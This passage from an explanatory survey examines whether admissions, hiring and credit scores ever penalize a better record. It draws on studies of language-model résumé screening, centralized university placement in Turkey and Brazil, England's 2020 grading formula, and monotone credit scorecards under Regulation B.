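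The percentages group judgments that stayed the same with judgments that moved the wrong way. Roy and colleagues also estimated the effect of each qualification, and a few effects have the wrong sign. Removing evidence of automated testing from the backend résumé raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by about 2 points. Adding experience with a hospital information system lowered MiniMax-M3's score for the operations manager by about 1.8. The estimates come without margins of error, so some of these reversals may be noise. Fifteen human experts also reviewed pairs of résumés, and about 80% of their judgments agreed with the intended order.

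Asked to compare two résumés directly, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. An applicant's result could therefore depend on the order of the files, a problem that scoring each résumé separately avoids.

A test can also check that irrelevant information leaves a judgment unchanged. Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, used GPT-5 to estimate the probability that an applicant's level on each skill was low, medium or high. They then added one interview answer and checked whether the relevant probability moved by more than 4 percentage points in the right direction. Strong new evidence raised the probability of "high" in 95% of tests, but an irrelevant answer also shifted at least one probability by more than 4 points in 98% of tests. When GPT-5 was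 given its previous estimates, strong evidence raised the probability of "high" in 97% of tests, and irrelevant answers caused a shift in only 2%. Checking only whether good evidence raised the estimate would have made the two versions look almost equally reliable.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, created 10,800 freelancer profiles covering every combination of a chosen set of attributes, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score each against 16 project descriptions on a 10-point scale. When the client wanted at least five years of experience, having only one year lowered the score by 2.25 points. Having nine years raised it by 0.07 points on average, so the model didn't penalize overqualified freelancers.

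Charging either less or more than the client's target price lowered an applicant's score. Some of the model's explanations cited a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience. Lowering the score for a low price is a fault if a lower price should count as better, which the client may know but the model has to infer. Because the data contain every combination of attributes, someone could count exactly how often a better attribute lowered the score. Hoffmann and colleagues report average effects, which can hide such reversals.

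### The same qualifications in different words

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether scores change when a résumé's writing changes but the qualifications stay the same. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and rewrote each résumé in four ways: with padding, as paragraphs instead of bullet points, in more polished prose, and with the layout damage that file conversion can cause. An automatic check discarded versions that changed the facts. Six small models scored each résumé separately.

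The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of the pairs with a known order. But 30% of its pairwise results changed when one of the rewrites replaced the original résumés, as did 29% to 46% of the other models' results. These changes include shifts to or from a tie and changes in comparisons between equally qualified candidates, so not all of them were reversals.

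The models have at most about 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the instability may be much lower in current systems, and it also varies by system and task. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that spelling errors had little effect on the scores from an automated system based on a language model until they corrupted more than 30% of the characters. Repeating text generally lowered the score, whereas it had raised scores in older systems.

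Sensitivity to wording matters for monotonicity because applicants can't add a qualification without writing about it. Suppose a new certificate is worth 3 points, but rewriting the résumé to include it can move the score by 5 points in either direction. The applicant may then score lower even though the certificate counted in their favor. Tests that edit only the relevant lines, such as those by Roy and colleagues, can miss such drops.

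### Admissions files

No published test seems to check whether adding an achievement to an admissions essay can lower the applicant's chances. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. The study generated 30,000 fictional college applicants without essays and had small versions of Qwen 2, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 decide whether to admit them to 60 American colleges.

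The researchers combined grades, test scores and activities into one index and divided it into five bands. For three of the models, moving up one band multiplied the odds of admission by between 2.45 and 3.83, which would raise a 20% chance to between 38% and 49%. Better records therefore helped on average, though they could still have hurt particular applicants. Llama 3.1 rejected nearly everyone when it gave only a decision, so it almost satisfied monotonicity simply because nearly all applicants got the same result.

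The models were less consistent about favoring the less fortunate. The odds of admission were 1.6 to 5.9 times as high for applicants who qualified for a fee waiver as for those who didn't, other things being equal. But the odds were slightly higher for applicants from richer zip codes than for those from poorer ones. If a developer checked only one of these features, the choice would determine whether the models appeared to favor poorer or richer applicants.

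### Order and demographic bias

A model can always prefer the better-qualified candidate and still favor one group among equally qualified candidates. The evidence so far suggests that doing well on tests of picking the stronger candidate doesn't ensure doing well on tests of treating equals alike, or vice versa. When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models chose white men least often overall. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, while Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at identifying the stronger candidate, showed a larger one. When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated the weaker one at similar rates across groups.

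Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar preferences in admissions. They used 1,500 fictional applications with personal statements. An automated system proposed characteristics that might sway the models, edited the applications to strengthen or remove each one, and looked for effects that the models mostly left out of their stated reasoning. Six of seven models had at least one such effect. All the effects favored women or racial minorities, by about 3 to 6 percentage points in admission rate. Claude Sonnet 4 admitted applicants with minority-sounding names 4.6 points more often than those with white-sounding names. The study set aside characteristics that the models often gave as reasons. The models would presumably give grades as a reason, so the results don't show whether better records helped. The same method of paired edits could test that.

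In Roy and colleagues' tests of four models, Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores responded least to added qualifications, and it was the only model whose scores differed significantly between groups of names common in the United States. None of the models showed significant differences for the Indian surnames. One model out of four with both problems is too little evidence to establish a link between them.

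Averages can also hide differences in how a model treats qualifications. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave women and men almost identical average scores, but it penalized women more for charging too little and less for lacking experience. A score can be monotone for both groups and still rise more for one than for the other after the same improvement.

### Extracting qualifications and combining them with a formula

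A partial remedy is to have the language model extract a list of attributes from the text, such as years of experience and whether the applicant knows SQL. A monotone formula then turns the list into a score. This guarantees monotonicity in the formula but not in the extraction.

Suppose the formula gives 15 points for automated testing and 5 for Docker, a tool for packaging software. An applicant adds a paragraph about Docker, and the model now extracts Docker but no longer extracts the testing experience. The score falls by 10 points, although the formula worked correctly. The whole system is monotone only if adding a qualification to the text never worsens any extracted attribute, and nobody can guarantee that for a language model.

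Roy and colleagues' checklist shows that extraction can vary widely between models. All four models reliably detected added qualifications. But when the researchers removed required qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the removal 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

Suppose two applicants differ only in that one has SQL experience, and a model correctly identifies SQL experience 95% of the time and its absence 87% of the time. If the model's errors are independent, the formula ranks the pair correctly in 83% of cases, ties them in 17% and reverses them in fewer than 1%. If the second rate falls to 26%, the formula ranks them correctly in 25% of cases, ties them in 72% and reverses them in 4%.

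Purdue University used a similar design to help select students for a summer research program. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how a model graded about 1,200 statements of purpose on six criteria, each from 0 to 3. The total, up to 18, is the sum of the six grades and is therefore monotone in them.

The grades depended on the model. Totals from three OpenAI models typically differed by about 2 points or less for strong statements, but by 4 or more for weak ones. The model had to support each grade with a quotation, so the program coordinator could check the grade without rereading the whole statement. Aggarwal and colleagues did not formally compare the grades with those of human readers.

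Someone also has to decide what each extracted attribute means. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to grade admissions essays. The grade for leadership potential depended on whether the applicant named a specific future leadership role and how many details they gave about it. A monotone formula with this input would give higher scores to applicants who described their plans in more detail, even if they were no more likely to become leaders.

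Chen and Xiao's experiment included a simple program that searched for set phrases and combined the results with a fixed formula. It ranked every pair correctly. Rewording never changed a result, but only because the rewrites kept the phrases it searched for. A real applicant who wrote "queried large databases" instead of "SQL" might get no credit. A language model is better suited to recognizing the paraphrase, but using one brings back the risk of extraction errors.

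A college or employer could reduce that risk by showing applicants the extracted list and letting them correct it before the formula runs. The guarantee would then apply to facts the applicant had confirmed, though someone would still have to verify the corrections. Anything the list leaves out, such as an essay's explanation for a one-year drop in grades, would not affect the score.

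## What admissions and hiring systems in use have shown

The best-documented cases of institutions penalizing a better record, or a stronger claim to help, involve hand-written rules or human decisions rather than learned models. Hand-written rules are easier to study because a researcher can read an ordinance and work out who loses under it, whereas few colleges or employers publish their models. These cases show that such reversals happen and how they arise, but not how common they are or whether learned scores produce more of them than people do.

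### University placement in Turkey

Turkey assigns university places centrally, by exam results. In *A tale of two mechanisms*, Balinski and Sönmez (1999) studied the hand-written algorithm Turkey used at the time. Programs weighted the exams differently. For example, engineering schools used a score that favored math, and medical schools used one that favored science.

The algorithm worked in rounds. For each type of score, it went down the ranking and gave each student the best remaining place of that type. A student who got places of two types kept the better one, and the next round reassigned the other. The algorithm stopped when nobody held more than one place.

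Suppose there is one place in engineering and one in medicine, and two students apply:

| | Math-weighted score | Science-weighted score | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | 60 | 80 | Engineering |
| Deniz | 80 | 60 | Medicine |

Deniz has the higher math-weighted score and gets engineering, while Elif gets medicine. Each holds one place, so the algorithm stops, although both would rather swap. Suppose Elif's science-weighted score had been 50. Deniz would have come first in both rankings, received both places and kept medicine. The next round would have given engineering to Elif, so a lower score would have got her the place she wanted.

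A placement procedure *respects improvements* if higher exam scores never give a student a worse place. This is a monotonicity constraint on the final assignment rather than on the score. Every program in the example ranks applicants by a score that rises with their exam marks, so an auditor who checked each program separately would find nothing wrong. Higher marks lead to a worse place because of the way the algorithm combines the programs' rankings.

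A different algorithm, student-proposing deferred acceptance, avoids it. Students apply to their first choices, and each program provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they can displace someone with a lower score. In the example, both students get their first choice immediately.

Balinski and Sönmez proved that this algorithm always respects improvements, and that it is the only procedure that does so while meeting three basic conditions: nobody gets a place they would refuse, no place stays empty if someone would prefer it to what they got, and nobody loses a place to a person with a lower score for it.

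The proof shows that the Turkish university placement procedure could penalize a student for doing better, but not how many students it affected. Aygün (2009), in *Secondary School Placement Problem in Turkey*, found that the system for placing eighth graders in high schools had the same flaw.

### Brazil's university quotas

In Brazil, the reversal concerned disadvantage rather than exam results. A 2012 law reserved half the places at federal universities for graduates of public high schools, with shares for low-income and minority students. In *College Admission with Multidimensional Privileges*, Aygün and Bó (2020) examined the selection rule that the Ministry of Education wrote to implement the law.

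The rule split each program's places into five pools. Four were for public school graduates, divided by whether they also claimed low income, minority status, both or neither. The fifth was open. In each pool, the applicants with the highest exam grades got the places. Claiming a disadvantage was optional.

In Aygün and Bó's example, a program has four open places and one in each reserved pool. Nine people apply, and the four with the highest grades claim no disadvantage and take the open places. The other five all went to public schools:

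| Rank by exam grade | Other claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Low income and minority | Admitted |
| 6th | Low income and minority | Rejected |
| 7th | Low income | Admitted |
| 8th | Minority | Admitted |
| 9th | None | Admitted |

The sixth applicant loses the only place in her pool to the fifth. If she had not claimed minority status, she would have competed with the seventh applicant instead and won. She has a better grade than three of the people admitted, and at least as many disadvantages as any of them.

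Within a pool, a higher exam grade never hurt an applicant's chances, so the rule was monotone in grades. It did not satisfy *privilege monotonicity*, Aygün and Bó's term for the requirement that claiming an additional disadvantage never causes an applicant to lose a place. This requirement is close to Wang and Gupta's principle "favor the less fortunate".

The rule would have worked as intended if students with more disadvantages always had lower grades, which was true only on average. In 2013, the cutoff, or lowest admitted grade, averaged 628 in the pool for low-income minority students and 666 for open places. But in 1,730 of 3,187 programs (54%), at least one pool had a higher cutoff than another pool that required fewer of the same claims. (The paper's abstract gives a more cautious figure of over 49%.) In 935 programs, for example, minority students who claimed low income faced a higher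 cutoff than those who didn't, by an average of about 12 points.

Economics at the Federal University of São Paulo was one of the programs with such a gap. The cutoff was 732.68 for public school graduates who claimed only low income, and 719.46 for those who claimed neither low income nor minority status. A low-income applicant with a grade of 725 would have been rejected if she reported her family's income and admitted if she left it out.

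Aygün and Bó had no data on rejected applicants, so they couldn't count how many people fell into such gaps. With almost 14 candidates per place, many probably did. But in 2013, the policy's first year, universities could reserve as few as 12.5% of their places, and Aygün and Bó expected the problem to become less common as that share rose to 50%.

Aygün and Bó's solution is to let applicants with more disadvantages compete for places reserved for people with fewer. In the example, the sixth applicant then gets in instead of the ninth, so the place intended for someone who claims only a public school education goes to an applicant who also claims another disadvantage. They prove that when disadvantaged applicants have high enough grades, no rule can both fill the exact quota for every combination of claims and avoid rejecting people in favor of applicants with lower grades and no additional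 disadvantage.

### Scoring too high for the police

The city of New London, Connecticut, penalized high scores on purpose. In 1996, Robert Jordan took a written test of cognitive ability for police jobs in the region and scored 33, which ABC News' *Court OKs Barring High IQs for Cops* describes as equivalent to an IQ of 125. The city interviewed only applicants who scored between 20 and 27. Jordan, who was 46, suspected age discrimination, and the city told him that his score was why it hadn't interviewed him only after he filed a complaint.

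The band was a hand-written rule. The test's manual suggested a median score of 21 for patrol officers and warned that overqualified people may get bored and quit. The city said it wanted to avoid training officers who would soon leave.

In *Jordan v. City of New London* (2000), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy. Nobody has a fundamental right to a police job, and the lower court had found that the rule didn't single out a group with special constitutional protection, so the city needed only a rational basis. Jordan had offered evidence that high scorers are not less satisfied with their jobs. The court replied that the city's belief had to be rational, not correct, and that the city could reasonably rely on the manual.

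The court decided only what the US Constitution allows, and expressly left open the possibility that the policy was unwise. Its order also sets no precedent. The case is therefore little help in deciding whether being overqualified is a fair ground for rejection. But it is unusually clear evidence that a reversal occurred, because the city itself gave the reason for rejecting Jordan, and he would have passed the screen with the same record and a score six points lower.

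### Applicants who would probably go elsewhere

The evidence about selective American colleges is much weaker. Avery, Glickman and colleagues (2004), in *A Revealed Preference Ranking of U.S. Colleges and Universities*, surveyed 3,240 high-achieving students about where they applied and which colleges admitted them. At MIT, the chance of admission rose steadily with SAT scores. At Harvard, it stayed at about 10% between the 93rd and 98th percentiles and then rose steeply. At Princeton, it was 20% at the 93rd percentile, fell to 10% at the 98th and rose again above that.

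Avery and colleagues suggest that Princeton was avoiding applicants whom its closest rivals were likely to admit. College guides at the time rewarded a high *yield*, the share of admitted students who enroll. Suppose a college wants 100 new students, and half of its good applicants would accept an offer. It can admit 200 of them and have a yield of 50%. If it replaces 50 of those offers with 125 to outstanding applicants, of whom one in five would come, it still gets 100 students, and better ones, but its yield falls to 36%.

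Avery, Glickman and colleagues (2012), in the journal version of the paper, prove that this incentive can undermine simple cutoffs. If colleges don't care about rankings based on yield, each one admits everyone above some level of ability. If they care enough about these rankings, and yield counts for enough in them, cutoffs at every college can't be stable, because at least one college would gain by rejecting some of its strongest applicants. They propose ranking colleges by which one students choose when several admit them. Losing an outstanding applicant to a more popular college would then have almost no effect on a college's ranking.

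Besides rankings, another possible motive is that colleges have to guess how many admitted students will accept. In 1995, Yale aimed for a class of 1,335 and got 1,415. *Decentralized College Admissions* (Che and Koh, 2016) shows in a theoretical model that colleges facing this uncertainty favor applicants whom their competitors are likely to overlook. A highly ranked applicant may then get fewer offers than a lower-ranked one.

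The Princeton figures don't prove that a higher SAT score hurt anyone, because they compare different people. Applicants at the 93rd percentile may have been stronger in other ways, for instance as athletes or musicians. If students with lower scores applied to Princeton only when they had such a strength, the admission rate could dip even though a higher score would have helped every applicant. Avery and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, not definitive. No written rule behind the dip is known, so if the dip was real, it came from the judgment of admissions staff.

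A learned model could easily produce the same pattern. At Ivy League colleges, each additional 10 points on one part of the SAT was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the chance that an admitted student enrolled. A model trained to predict enrollment would tend to rate applicants with lower scores as more likely to enroll, and a college that used those predictions to choose whom to admit would penalize high scores even if no one intended it.

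### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, England graded students in a way that kept them in the right order but still struck the public as unfair. The pandemic had forced the cancellation of A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Schools instead sent the regulator, Ofqual, an estimated grade for each student and a ranking of their students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

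Ofqual's statisticians wrote a formula that, for larger classes, used the ranking but not the estimated grades. It predicted how many students at the school would get each grade, based on the school's results in recent years and on how well its current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in order of rank.

If the formula predicts two As, eight Bs and ten Cs for a class of 20, the two top-ranked students get As. The third gets a B, even if her teachers are sure she would have earned an A. A weaker student could get an A at a school with better past results.

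The formula was monotone in a student's rank within the school, but this did not help the student ranked third. Even if she had worked much harder than students in previous years, her grade would have stayed the same unless she overtook one of the two students above her. The formula also favored schools with better past results, so requiring that grades never fall as those results improve would only have preserved the feature that people objected to.

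Nearly 40% of the grades came out lower than the teachers' estimates. In very small classes, the estimates counted instead of the formula, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common. After protests, the government abandoned the formula within days and let students keep their teachers' estimates when they were higher.

### Rewards for hiding a better record

If a rule penalizes a better record, applicants gain by hiding or lowering it. Suppose applicants can report any value up to their true z, but nothing above it. Someone who knows the rule will report whichever value scores highest, so their actual result is

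g(x, z) = the largest value of f(x, z′) for any z′ ≤ z.

If everyone knows the rule and can freely hide their achievements, the best outcome an applicant can get never falls as z rises, even when the rule isn't monotone, because a higher z only adds options. An applicant in New London who was capable of scoring 33 could have left enough questions blank to score 25. If the accepted score range had been public, it would mainly have screened out people who were too honest to do this.

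Monotonicity has a practical justification that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of merit. A reversal benefits people who know about it and makes the records less informative, because a score of 25 may come from someone who could have scored 33. Aygün and Bó describe both problems in Brazil, where students who exchanged information about each other's applications had an advantage, and students' claims about their backgrounds were unreliable. The harm is greater if students learn less instead of just reporting less, which is a danger with the group-blind rule in Ray and Sethi's theorem.

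But exploiting a reversal takes information that applicants often lack. Elif would have needed to know Deniz's scores and preferences. In Brazil, public school graduates who weren't minorities faced a higher cutoff if they claimed low income in only 452 of the 3,187 programs, so hiding their income without knowing the cutoffs would have been a bad bet. An applicant to a college that worries about yield has little reason to do badly on the SAT deliberately, because they can promise to enroll instead, and Avery and colleagues note that colleges lower their standards for applicants who do.

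Applicants may also be able to leave out an attribute altogether. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*. Let x be an applicant's full record and x_S the same record with only the attributes in the set S reported. Nobody has a reason to withhold anything if

f(x) ≥ f(x_S) for every x and every S.

An ordinary monotonicity constraint doesn't prevent applicants from gaining by withholding a score. Suppose a college's score never falls as SAT scores rise, but the model treats a missing SAT score as a 1200. An applicant with an 1100 can then gain by leaving it out. To remove the incentive, the college must give a missing score no more credit than the lowest possible one. That is harsh on people who couldn't afford the test or had nowhere to take it, so a college may reasonably accept some withholding instead.

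The condition that nobody gains by withholding information also doesn't guarantee monotonicity. If New London had turned away everyone without a test score, nobody would have gained by withholding a score of 33, even though a 25 was better. But if applicants could take the test twice and choose which results to report, someone with a 25 and a 33 might gain by withholding the 33.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues offer three ways to train a model that meets their condition. One finds the most accurate such model if the true distribution of applicants is known, but it can overfit when the developer has only a sample. Another modifies logistic regression so that revealing an attribute never lowers the score.

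### Why a monotone score doesn't settle the decision

Even if nobody hides anything and the score is monotone, applicants can't tell from their score alone whether they will get in. Suppose a program has two places, and Ana, Ben and Cara apply with scores of 80, 75 and 70. Ben is admitted if only these three apply, but rejected if Dan also applies with an 85, although nothing about Ben or the model has changed.

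*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) measures this dependence in two ways. The *instability* of a selection rule is the largest number of existing applicants whose decisions can change when one more person applies. Its *variability* is the number of different admitted applicants who could lose their place, depending on who the new person is.

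A fixed cutoff has an instability of zero, since each decision depends only on that applicant's score, but it can't guarantee that a program fills exactly its number of places. Dong and colleagues prove that any rule that fills exactly that number whenever enough people apply has an instability of at least one. If the program ranks everyone by a single score, both measures equal one, because a higher-ranked newcomer always displaces the lowest-ranked person admitted.

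Other rules are less predictable. If a school fills half its places by English scores and the rest by math scores, the person a newcomer displaces may depend on whether the newcomer is good at English or math. Suppose a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and has filled its spare places with bassists. When one more cellist applies, the department admits the cellist and a violinist it had rejected, and drops two bassists. The decisions for three existing applicants change, so the instability is at least three.

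Dong and colleagues prove that no model that scores applicants separately can reproduce an admissions rule whose instability or variability is greater than one, even if the school adjusts the cutoff to fit each year's applicants. This limit also applies to monotone models. In tests on high school admissions in New York City, predictions got worse as applicants differed more from those in the training data, and the decline was larger for schools with more unstable and variable rules.

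If a program admits the people with the highest scores, a monotone score still guarantees that a better record never lowers an applicant's chance of admission. For any given set of competitors, an applicant who gets in would also have got in with a better record. This is true for every set, so it is also true on average. But the guarantee assumes that the competitors stay the same. If everyone's grades rise but the number of places doesn't, some people will be rejected despite having improved.

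Schools can give applicants a more useful forecast by simulating the selection process. In the 2024–25 application year, New York's education department introduced a tool that shows students whether their chance of getting into a high school is low, medium or high. According to Dong and colleagues, the tool applies the schools' known rules to an assumed set of applicants and uses no machine learning.

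Dong and colleagues mention a highly selective American college that uses a learned model to group applications and set the order in which staff read them. With a monotone score, a stronger application would come no later in that order than an otherwise identical weaker one.

### What learned scores would change in Denmark

Denmark admits students to university programs centrally, mainly through a simple monotone ranking by average high school grade. Applicants can also ask for a separate ranking by human assessors. Between 25% and 30% of students drop out, and replacing the grade ranking with a learned one might lower that rate.

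*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) used Danish national records to train models that predict whether a student will complete a program. The main models used the student's middle and high school grades and the program they enrolled in. No Danish university was using the models, so the results come from a simulation on past students.

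| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average grade and program | Up to 0.646 |
| Logistic regression | 0.685 |
| Gradient boosted trees | 0.685 |
| LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) | 0.674 |
| Transformer (the type of network behind language models) | 0.696 |

Nielsen and colleagues then simulated a recent policy that cut university intake by 10%. They compared two ways of cutting the students admitted on their average grade. One dropped the tenth with the lowest averages in each program, and the other dropped the tenth that a model ranked lowest. The students dropped using the models had a completion rate at least 9.8 percentage points lower than those dropped by grade average. If 1,000 students had been admitted, each method would have dropped 100, but the group dropped using a model would have included about ten fewer people who went on to graduate. For students admitted through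 human assessment, the difference was at least 6.5 points.

These gains assume that the change wouldn't affect which programs students applied to or switched between. The models' accuracy varied across groups about as much as that of the current rankings. But their average predictions differed between groups, generally disadvantaging groups that had historically done worse, as well as men.

Denmark would also lose the guarantee that a better mark never lowers a student's score. Ranking by average grade is monotone in every mark, because a better mark in any subject raises the average, but a learned model may not be. If students with high marks in one subject drop out more often than others with the same marks elsewhere, logistic regression will give that subject a negative weight, and a better mark in it will lower the student's score.

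The results suggest that a monotone model could keep most of the transformer's improvement over average grades. Logistic regression achieved nearly four-fifths of that improvement, and making it monotone only requires that no mark has a negative weight. Before adopting such a model, a ministry should test how much the restriction would reduce accuracy on the Danish data.

The input that helped most was the list of programs each student had applied to, in order of preference. The best models also used this list, and reached an AUC of up to 0.705. Nielsen and colleagues point out that using it makes a model more accurate but easier to manipulate. If students learned that the model favored people who applied to only one program, some would drop their second choices to improve their scores. A monotonicity constraint can't prevent this, because preference lists can't be ranked from worse to better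 as grades can.

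## Monotone scores in lending practice and law

Monotone scores are more established in lending than in admissions or hiring. Anyone who reads a traditional credit scorecard can spot a reversal, where a worse record earns more points, and banks have validators who check models before they are used. American lenders must also give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is awkward if the score contains reversals.

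### Scorecards

A scorecard divides each attribute into ranges, called bins, and gives each bin a number of points. An applicant's score is the total. Lenders often derive the points from a quantity called *weight of evidence*, which Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, define for bin j as

WoE_j = ln(P_g(j) / P_b(j)).

Here P_g(j) is the share of all good borrowers who fall in the bin, and P_b(j) is the share of all bad borrowers who do. A positive value means people in the bin are safer than average.

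Suppose a lender's past borrowers had these records, and the points are 50 plus 20 times the weight of evidence:

| Missed payments in two years | Share of good borrowers | Share of bad borrowers | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 0.69 | 64 |
| 1 | 15% | 30% | −0.69 | 36 |
| 2 | 3% | 22% | −1.99 | 10 |
| 3 or more | 2% | 8% | −1.39 | 22 |

Someone with three missed payments gets 12 points more than someone with two. If the data contain 100 bad borrowers, only eight of them are in the last bin, so the difference is probably noise. An analyst who sees the table can merge the last two bins into one, which holds 5% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones and is worth 14 points.

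A neural network has no such table. *Trusted AI*, from the credit scoring company FICO, describes a partial substitute. The company limits each hidden unit to one or two inputs, so that staff can inspect what the unit has learned, and adds monotonicity constraints during training.

### Reasons for rejection

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant's score was too low.

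Suppose Carla has two missed payments and gets 182 points for the rest of her record. The lender accepts applicants with at least 200.

| Carla's missed payments | Original scorecard | After merging the bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218, accept | 218, accept |
| 2 (her actual record) | 192, reject | 196, reject |
| 3 | 204, accept | 196, reject |

The lender tells her that her two missed payments were a principal reason for the denial. She can't undo them, but on the original scorecard, missing a third would get her the loan. A program that searched for the smallest change she could still make to get approved might recommend that. After the merger, another missed payment wouldn't help her, and a monotonicity constraint guarantees that it wouldn't help any applicant if everything else stays the same.

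Regulation B wouldn't require the lender to disclose the reversal. Under the official commentary, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. "Missed payments" would be an acceptable reason too, and Carla would read it as "too many". The commentary also requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even when applicants can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. So a reversal makes the stated reason misleading, but it doesn't by itself make the score unlawful.

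The constraint supports advice about only one attribute at a time. If Carla uses $5,000 of savings to pay off card debt, she has less debt but also less savings, so her score may rise or fall.

### Regulation B's rule on age

The clearest legal rule of this kind concerns age. In Regulation B, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age to predict repayment, but the system may not assign the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older) "a negative factor or value" (*§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*).

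The CFPB's commentary makes this precise for systems that give points for age. Elderly applicants must get at least as many points as the most favored younger group. If x is the rest of the record, this means

f(x, a) ≥ f(x, a′) whenever a ≥ 62 and a′ < 62.

This rule is weaker than monotonicity in age. Any score that never falls as age rises satisfies it, but so do some scores that fall. Suppose a lender gives 5 points to applicants under 30, 20 points to those aged 30 to 44, and 12 points to those aged 45 to 61. Applicants aged 62 and over must then get at least 20. The drop from 20 to 12 is lawful, although a monotonicity constraint would forbid it. A 75-year-old may also get fewer points than a 65-year-old, as long as both get at least 20.

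Lenders that use separate scorecards for different ages can avoid the comparison. BankersOnline, a trade website, describes a 63-year-old who fails her age group's scorecard but would have passed the one for applicants 25 and under. Under the commentary, if her scorecard covers a wide range of ages, the system doesn't count as scoring age. If it covers a narrower range, the lender must make sure the system doesn't penalize elderly applicants as a class.

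The rule is stricter when a loan officer judges the application. The officer can't reject an applicant for being 60, but may consider whether the income of an applicant who is about to retire will last until the loan ends. Any lender may favor applicants aged 62 and over.

Regulation B generally bars lenders from considering race or sex, whether for or against an applicant. It also requires them to judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. Wang and Gupta's two-input model for Taiwanese credit card users was monotone in late payments, but its other input was marital status, so an American lender probably couldn't use it.

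The age rule has the same wording in the Government Publishing Office's 2014 edition of the federal rules as in the current text of the regulation, which includes the amendments that took effect in July 2026.

### Law, supervision and custom

Regulation B has no general rule that a score must rise with income or fall with missed payments, and lenders do not have to consider income at all. According to BankersOnline's *Validating a Credit Scoring System* (2001), the regulation requires statistical validation only if the lender wants to use age as a scoring factor.

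In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance (SR 11-7) that asked banks to show that their models were conceptually sound and to keep testing them. The guidance doesn't have the force of law and doesn't mention monotonicity. Using a monotone score is one way to show that a model is conceptually sound. A bank could also defend a reversal in the score's direction with evidence, for example if people who never use their credit cards default more often than people who use them a little.

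Much of the pressure to use monotone scores in lending comes from custom. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* describes validation teams that would reject a scorecard, however well it fitted the data, if using more of one's credit limit lowered the estimated risk. FICO writes that banks often have to show regulators that a model's behavior is "palatable", meaning reasonable and acceptable, but it cites no rule.

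Papers often blur these differences, and two from October 2026 by the same author, Yew Lee Tan, contradict each other. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation* calls its version of the constraint "not a regulatory mandate", but *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* states that regulated credit scoring requires it. The first description is more accurate, because the 2011 guidance that the second paper relies on calls for sound models but does not prescribe this constraint.

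### Monotone models of payment histories

Both papers constrain risk scores computed from a borrower's monthly history, such as balances or months overdue. Raising any one month's figure while the others stay the same must not lower the predicted risk.

The basic model keeps two running numbers. With x_t as the figure for month t, they are

e_t = αe_{t−1} + g₁(x_t) and m_t = max(m_{t−1}, g₂(x_t)),

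where α is between 0 and 1 and neither g₁ nor g₂ ever falls. The first number is a fading total and the second is the worst month so far. Suppose α is 0.5, both functions leave x unchanged, and a borrower's months overdue are 0, 2, 0, 0. The fading total goes 0, 2, 1, 0.5, and the worst month stays at 2. If the overdue month had come last, the total would have ended at 2, so recent trouble counts for more. Raising any month's figure can't lower either number, and the final score never falls as they rise.

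A small change can break monotonicity. Suppose the old total decays faster after a bad month, so that the model multiplies it by 0.9 if nothing is overdue and by 0.1 if the borrower is one month behind. A borrower with a total of 10 goes to 9 by paying on time, but to 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2 by missing the payment. Tan therefore allows a borrower's own figures to slow the decay but never to speed it up.

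The constraint also rules out some attributes that lenders commonly use, such as the change in a balance. A score can be monotone in the computed change and still favor someone with a worse history, as with the improvement in a student's GPA. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation* defends the stricter constraint because it keeps clear the direction of the reasons given to rejected applicants.

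In that paper's simulations, the constraint lowered AUC by at most about 0.0017 compared with unconstrained models of the same histories. Tan found a larger loss on real data, using 300,000 cases with 229 attributes from a competition run by the lender Home Credit. Constraining the 147 attributes with a clear direction lowered AUC from 0.814 to 0.809. Dropping the other 82 lowered it further, to 0.801, so on these data excluding the attributes without a clear direction reduced AUC more than constraining the rest.

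On American Express data, an unconstrained model lowered the predicted risk in 9% to 15% of tests where Tan moved an attribute in the riskier direction. But Tan estimated the riskier direction from the data. Of 15 series of monthly figures, the estimates reversed two among customers in general and four in the data used to develop a model for the highest-risk customers. At least two series therefore got opposite directions depending on whose records Tan used, which would be hard to explain to a rejected applicant.

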